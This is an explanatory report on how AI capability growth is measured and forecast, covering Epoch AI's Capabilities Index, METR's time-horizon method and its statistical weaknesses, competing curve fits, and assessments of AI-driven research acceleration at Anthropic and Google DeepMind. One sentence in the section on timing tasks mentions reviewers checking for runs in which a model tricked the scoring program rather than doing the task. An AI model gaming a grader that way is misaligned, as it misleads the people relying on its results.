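This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models link them. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one. Its odds of success are 9 and 0.43, so the hard benchmark cuts the odds by a factor of 21. Model Y was tested only on the hard benchmark and model Z only on the easy one, and both scored 60%. If a is the same for both benchmarks, Y has 21 times Z's odds on either. Y would score about 97% on the easy benchmark, and Z about 7% on the hard one. Nordhaus linked old and new measures of computing speed in much the same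 way, using machines that both measures covered.

The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, explains that Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. On any one benchmark, the same difference always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

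*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research and development, adapts Epoch AI's method to individual tasks and defines its unit explicitly. Each ten-point gain multiplies an agent's odds of success on a task by e, or about 2.7. An agent has a 50% chance on a task at its own level, roughly 27% on a task ten points harder and 12% on one twenty points harder. The strongest agent is about level with the median task, so the benchmark can still distinguish stronger agents.

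The Capabilities Index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They found that estimated ability rose linearly over time, although their model contained no information about dates or computing power. On this scale, a linear rise means that the odds of success on any benchmark grow exponentially. The same progress can therefore appear linear or exponential, depending on whether the vertical axis shows ability or odds.

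*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch AI's index with one built from a different set of benchmarks. From March 2024 to October 2026, the frontier rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year on Epoch AI's index and by 1.24 on the other, so the choice of benchmarks made little difference to the measured pace. The two indices also have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, but this is less informative because some of that agreement is unavoidable when newer models score higher on nearly everything.

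### Timing the tasks

The time horizon covers a narrower range of work than the Capabilities Index, but its unit is easy to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it using tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, plus 66 new, shorter tasks. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has precise instructions and a result that a computer can score.

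METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Because the professionals have no background in the project, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code might be much faster.

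The human times rest on limited data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task, but 29% of the tasks have no usable timings. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then attempts every task six to eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and run commands over many steps. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models used the same scaffold, with slight changes for two of them. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

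### One curve for each model

From these attempts METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a research note by Alexander Barry. It is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%. The fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, and METR carries it out separately for each model. Similar tasks belong to the same family, and each task's weight is one over the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

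The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate, such as h/4^(1/β) for 80%. An early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. The next table uses that value to calculate the success rates of four models with different horizons.

| Task length | 2-hour horizon | 4-hour horizon | 8-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon |
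|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| 10 hours | 20% | 31% | 45% | 60% |

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may complete some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same task gave the same result every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running each task more often therefore adds little information, and only more tasks can make the estimates much more precise.

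### One line across the models

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for record-setting models and fits a straight line, as Koh and Magee did for batteries and power lines.

The logistic curve in the earlier calculation describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths. Its ceiling is 100% because no probability can be higher, so it has no bearing on whether this trend will level off. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a finding, and the method would have shown a slowdown if there had been one.

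An exponential trend in the horizon is also compatible with S-curves in test scores. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows a logistic curve over time, as in each row of the table. With β at 0.86, the success rate takes 7.4 doublings to rise from 10% to 90%, or about 2.6 years if each doubling takes 131 days. Scores on a benchmark of only ten-hour tasks would grow rapidly and then plateau, while the horizon kept growing at the same rate.

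### How the estimated doubling time has changed

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR kept adding models to the series that year, then released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The table compares the two versions, using figures METR published with the revision. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

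| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The identical figures for the whole period offer limited reassurance, because version 1.1 reuses METR's earlier estimates for the oldest models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) instead of retesting them. For the period in which METR retested models at both ends, the new estimate of the doubling time is a fifth shorter.

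With the new tasks, the estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The measured improvement between the same two models therefore went from 34-fold to 89-fold. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and it believes the new set probably has a slightly different range of difficulty. It also switched to different software for running the tests, but that had much less effect. The estimated growth rate thus depends on the set of tasks as well as on the models. Because most tasks are in both versions of the set, the published intervals understate how different the results are.

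The starting year matters even more. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 7.4 doublings away. Those doublings would take four years at the rate since 2019, 2.7 years at version 1.1's rate since 2023, and 1.8 years at its rate since 2024. Kwa and colleagues used the slowest of these rates to predict that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

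In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program used regularization, a penalty on steep curves meant to prevent overfitting, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so it puts the horizon too high. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It affects the trend less, because a 20% cut at the end of a series that has doubled about six and a half times lengthens the doubling time by only about 5%.

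Ajeya Cotra of METR used the trend to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, to allow for the faster recent growth. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimate was already about 12 hours. The point estimates for the two models imply a doubling in about two months, but their confidence intervals overlap from 5.3 to 12 hours, so the pair can't establish any particular rate.

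### What happens when the tasks run out

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time.

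METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and refits the curve to each sample. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, some samples contain very few failures. The fitted curve then falls so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite, which is under 30 hours. This is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, which was only 2.3 times the lower limit.

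A simplified calculation shows how quickly the precision disappears. It assumes that a suite has 20 unrelated tasks of about ten hours each and that β is known to be 0.86. The third column gives the observed success rate plus or minus one standard error.

| Success rate on ten-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 6–17 hours |
| 65% | 21 hours | 12–37 hours |
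| 80% | 50 hours | 28–113 hours |
| 95% | 305 hours | 130 to more than 20,000 hours |

A model that completed every task in the suite would have an infinite estimated horizon. The horizon therefore still has the ceiling problem of a bounded score, because near the top of the suite one or two tasks can change the estimate by as much as several years of progress would.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Version 1.1 of the task set had twice as many long tasks as its predecessor, which cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. For the next model, however, the ratio was 5.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

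Analytical choices that hardly affect weaker models also begin to matter for stronger ones. METR's research note gives the horizon of Opus 4.6 under each of several changes to the standard logistic fit.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
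| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out published tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, removing the failures on very short tasks lowers the 50% horizon by three hours, although the model has done strictly better. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even occasional failures make a shallower curve fit best, and that curve crosses 50% later. The 80% horizon changes more sensibly, almost doubling to over two hours.

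The published tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and for most models leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6 it lowers the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks, in which the model has to improve machine-learning systems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry suspects the model is just good at this kind of work. If so, the longer horizon is real, but it depends on how many such tasks METR happened to include.

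The adjustment for errors in task length is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that appear longest. Barry added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without errors. In individual simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

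All of these changes lower the horizon, whereas most of the confidence interval lies above the central estimate. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors that push every estimate in the same direction. The lower half of the range for Opus 4.6 therefore seems more plausible than it would from the interval alone. The same changes affect most earlier models much less, so the latest points on the chart, which matter most to a forecaster, are the least reliable.

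### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept the logistic form but replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve that can only stay level or rise. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length can differ.

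In one analysis, task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model that can do three-minute tasks can therefore also do many half-hour tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

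The evidence for this is good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families, predicted results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had withheld every family once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and their models did better than the simple logistic on all of them. The comparison was demanding because they used a version of the simple logistic with the same β for every AI model. Barry had already found that this version predicts withheld tasks better than METR's published method.

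The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. Forecasts that use only recent models therefore need little correction, but anyone fitting a line to the whole record should be wary of reading much into a burst or pause in the middle.

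Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, as the Capabilities Index does, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities reproduce METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved time horizons do. METR's straight line may therefore be best read as a steady rise in ability on this set of tasks, which would agree with the linear rise that Ho and colleagues found across many benchmarks. Converting ability into hours of human work is reliable only if human time is closely related to difficulty. The relation is strong for METR's software tasks but weak in some other fields, such as video understanding.

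### Errors in the human times

The standard analysis treats the length of every task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, drops this assumption. It recalculates the horizons and the trend, allowing for tasks with few human attempts, for failed attempts and for tasks that no human completed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because an average of successful times leaves out the people who would have needed longer. Ordinary uncertainty about the human times had a smaller effect, widening the confidence intervals by 14%.

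If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, the true horizons are 2.3 times as long as the reported ones. Correcting them would move the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. At 131 days per doubling, the line would reach any given horizon about five months earlier. Forecasts of when AI will reach a particular horizon are therefore less reliable than the growth rate alone would suggest.

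The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the people who did one-hour tasks were typical, but those who did ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as typical people would. The ten-hour tasks would then take typical people 20 hours, so an increase in a model's measured horizon from one hour to ten would really be a 20-fold improvement instead of a tenfold one. The true doubling time over that stretch would be 23% shorter than the measured one. Detecting this would require data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

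The long tasks deserve the most suspicion here too, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. If experts tend to overestimate or underestimate long tasks in particular, the error affects the latest models much more than the early ones, so it changes the slope of the trend.

### Extending the series with longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR would need much longer ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

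Longer tasks are expensive to time, since a single attempt can occupy a professional for days or weeks. They also bring back the problem of unequal steps. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue beyond the present range. If difficulty barely increases between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a slightly better model could have a horizon five times longer. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall while ability keeps growing at the same rate. A straight-line fit would not reveal either change, so an analyst might mistake it for a change in the pace of AI progress.

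Task length also depends on what counts as a single task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Cotra argues that most long software projects can also be partly split up. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually divide a month's work. If agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks can also divide larger projects and coordinate the parts, they might handle projects of almost any size, and their measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

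One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. This would give less credit to tasks that are long only because they have many separable parts. But the time a team saves over one person depends on how divisible the project is, and a team may save none on an indivisible one, so no single factor would convert one-person times into team times. To continue the existing record, METR would have to measure a range of tasks both ways and retest older models on them.

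## Whether AI progress is exponential, logistic or accelerating

Analysts have fitted exponential, logistic and superexponential curves to METR's time horizons, and the three give very different forecasts. By late 2026 there were enough new measurements to test some of those forecasts.

### METR's case for the exponential

METR compared the exponential with a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and with a hyperbolic curve. The exponential fitted much better than either on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. Its R² is 0.98, but even a value this high rules out few other curves when a series climbs this steeply.

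METR rejected the logistic for a different reason. It had seen no sign of slowing, and when all the data come from the left side of an S-curve, small changes in them can move the fitted ceiling enormously. That makes a fitted ceiling hard to trust, but a real ceiling may still exist.

### A logistic fit with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, so if the curve is right, absolute growth was already slowing when they published in February 2026. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

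A logistic reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the value on that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on June 6, the inflection date, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

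METR had already measured a longer horizon than that by December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.8 hours. David Rein of METR discussed this figure two weeks later in AXRP's podcast episode *47* (2026). The estimate had a wide margin of error and could have been a fluke on its own, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours. The lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, and the lowest figure from METR's own reanalysis, 5 hours 20 minutes, are both well above 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least" 16 hours, according to an Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI, which was about the longest horizon METR's tasks could measure.

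The fit went wrong largely because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in raw units, so the newest models almost entirely determined the curve. It typically misses by about 5 minutes, which is small compared with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but far longer than GPT-2's entire horizon.

The early models had little effect on the fit. A logistic with this ceiling and midpoint, rising as steeply as the measurements did between o3 and GPT-5, doubles every 87 days in its early part. It therefore gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a ten-thousandth of a second, shorter than any task a person could do. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted the last year and a half of data, when horizons happened to rise by roughly similar numbers of minutes. Their midpoint also fell close to the end of the data, where early logistic fits tend to put it whether or not growth is about to slow.

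### A product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is

h = γ₁·b(t)·(1 + γ₂·r(t)).

Here b is the capability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r are logistic curves, and r applies only to models trained to reason, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They multiply the two because reasoning adds little without a strong base model. In their account, base capabilities leveled off once further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall capability growing. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024, for b and June 6, 2026, for r.

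They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified case, the product of k logistic curves that are equally steep and have evenly spaced midpoints. Well before its midpoint, each curve grows exponentially at a rate of 1, so the product grows at rate k. Each time one of the curves passes its midpoint, it stops contributing, and the growth rate falls by 1. If the midpoints are α apart (α must be at least 2), the product during this stage is roughly

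f(t) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − t/α)²),

and after the last midpoint it levels off.

The theorem fits METR's record less well than it may seem to. With three curves, the doubling time is 0.23 units at first, then 0.35, then 0.69, after which growth ends. Doubling times should therefore lengthen as components mature, but METR's became shorter. The full model can produce faster growth only because r switches on partway through, which the theorem leaves out. The arrival of a new component explains the recent record better than multiplication does.

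Ge and colleagues scored all their curves by mean squared error in the horizon.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure matched | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons | 27 |
| Product of two logistics | Success or failure on each task | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Product of two splines (flexible curves) | Success or failure on each task | 512 |
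| Product of two exponentials | Success or failure on each task | 2,875 |

The scores mostly reflect what each curve was fitted to match. Only the single logistic was fitted to the quantity in the last column, and it has by far the lowest error. The product of two exponentials becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly, yet its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

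The product model's projection was also too low, though by less than the single logistic's. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Extending GPT-5's horizon at one doubling every seven months gives about 4 hours in February 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, and 6 hours in June. By then the reasoning curve is at half its ceiling and can at most double, so the model implies a plateau at about 12 hours, or a little more if base models are still improving. Mythos Preview had probably passed that level by May.

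The more general claim, that growth depends on a succession of breakthroughs, could still be true. This seems to have been the case in chips, where each pulse of improvement leveled off before the next one began. Ge and colleagues say the data cannot show whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology. The later measurements do not answer it either, since they show only that reasoning, or something that came after it, had more room to grow than the fitted curves allowed.

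### Shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a superexponential projection in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4/0.1 = 40 months, so this curve, like a hyperbolic one, becomes infinite at a finite date.

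In 2025, AI fell well short of the projection. Commenters on tdo's posts pointed out that the superexponential line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5, released in August, reached 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 still reached only a little over an hour in February 2026. The scenario also projected that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%.

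In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt described having seen a reasonable case for expecting 50% horizons of eight hours by that August, if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so growth had sped up by about 50% without any very large jumps. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that by January 2026 *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was rethinking the timeline and expected the major milestones later.

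The new measurements in early 2026 reversed that trend in opinion. That spring, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons it gave included METR's new set of tasks and newly tested models.

However, shorter doubling times in more recent data do not by themselves show that growth is superexponential. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months from then on, a line fitted to data from 2019 onward would give a doubling time between those two values. Starting the fit in 2023 would give a shorter one, and starting it in 2024 would give four months. The estimates would shrink even though the rate changed only once. If growth were superexponential, doubling times would keep shrinking after 2024 instead of staying at four months.

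The evidence for acceleration was mixed in early 2026. Anthropic wrote that progress was accelerating and gave three milestones a year apart: 4-minute tasks for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 12-hour tasks for Opus 4.6. The first gap implies a doubling every 2.7 months and the second every 4 months, which is a slowdown. But given the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the second doubling time could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 months. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the post-2024 trend at the 50% level, and on it or slightly below at the 80% level.

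Mythos Preview looked more like an acceleration. Todd used its score on another index to estimate a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, which would be six months of progress in two months. The estimate assumed the usual relation between that index and time horizons, and nobody could check it because METR's longest task took 30 hours.

### How to test for a change of slope

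Suppose y is an ability score or the logarithm of a time horizon, either of which rises in a straight line if progress is steady. The usual test for acceleration fits

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − s),

where s is the date of the break, b is the slope before it and c is the change in slope. If c is clearly above zero, progress has sped up. When the analyst has a reason to choose s before looking at the data, such as the date of a known change in training methods, an ordinary significance test works, provided it allows for errors that persist from one model to the next.

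Analysts usually notice a bend in the chart and then test for a break at that date. This exaggerates the evidence for a break, because even a series with a constant underlying slope appears to bend somewhere by chance, and the analyst has picked the date where the bend looks greatest. With ten independent tests at different dates, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time in a series with no break. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A fairer test is to simulate many series without a break, apply the same search to each, and count how often it finds a change as large as the one in the real data.

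A single jump can also look like a change of slope. For example, an index might rise 15 points a year, jump 5 points at once and then continue at its old rate. The next table shows the growth an analyst would measure starting just before the jump.

| Time since just before the jump | Total rise | Apparent annual rate | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5 points | 25 points | 1.67 times |
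| 1 year | 20 points | 20 points | 1.33 times |
| 2 years | 35 points | 17.5 points | 1.17 times |

An announcement of faster progress a few months after an exceptional model is weak evidence that the slope has really changed, because only more data can show whether the apparent acceleration persists or fades.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with some of these problems by testing curves on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, scored their predictions for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: its Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It also prepared each series in four ways, because frequent releases can make progress look faster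 than it is.

On the first three measures, the best predictions generally came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models had a one-time advantage and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused on in training. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

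This is fairly strong evidence that progress sped up around 2024, although the researchers already knew that reasoning models had succeeded when they chose to give them their own line. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not settle on an exact growth rate. Six of the eight curves could only hold steady or speed up, so the study compares acceleration with steady growth and does not test whether a plateau is near.

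The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work, because the three measures that show it consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued on some capabilities, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

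### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public data leave out the models that companies use internally before release. In 2026 Anthropic let METR staff examine some of its internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

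The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

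METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up is 1.9, the increase is 0.9 and AI's part of it is 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

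Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For an outside reader, the estimate of how fast the index rose is therefore better supported than the estimate of how much AI contributed.

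The unreleased models partly determine whether the index shows a new slope or a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos Preview with no later change in pace, but that the internal models do not. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A jump alone would have to be about 14 points, almost a year of progress at the earlier rate, to produce the same rise over a year.

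A smaller jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or about 25 points a year. The two accounts differ by only 4 points after another year, so the choice hardly affects a short forecast, but the smaller change of slope leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI research assistants.

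In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's speedup could have come from the same advance in training that had reached OpenAI earlier. On Epoch AI's index, each company sped up once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. A shared advance of this kind would raise the growth rate once without starting a cycle in which better AI produces still faster progress.

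METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes the *current* acceleration mainly to AI. A single slope fitted to all the scores since October 2025 cannot show that one cause replaced another, and the evidence that might show this is largely redacted.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

At almost the same time, in October, Google DeepMind said that its internal capability index had instead risen at a steady rate and that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

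Both reports may be right, since they concern different companies, which may use AI differently in their research. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers could reflect a mix of labs that sped up and labs that did not. The indices may also weight tasks differently. Gemini 4 Argon's score could equally be the start of a steeper slope, which one model is not enough to establish. The company's own account is also not entirely consistent. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

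Growth rates are also hard to compare between indices. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each additional point represents the same increase in capability, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, the question of whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down has no definite answer. Stretching the upper part of an index turns a steady rise into an acceleration without changing how the models rank. In METR's data, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty.

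Lewis's argument is strong against claims about capability in general, but it matters less for a forecast on a stated scale. A prediction of a 24-hour time horizon by a certain date can be right or wrong even if the time horizon is an imperfect measure of ability.

### Dated forecasts and their results

On January 14, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest measured horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, which implied a doubling about every five months. On March 5, after METR had tested Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

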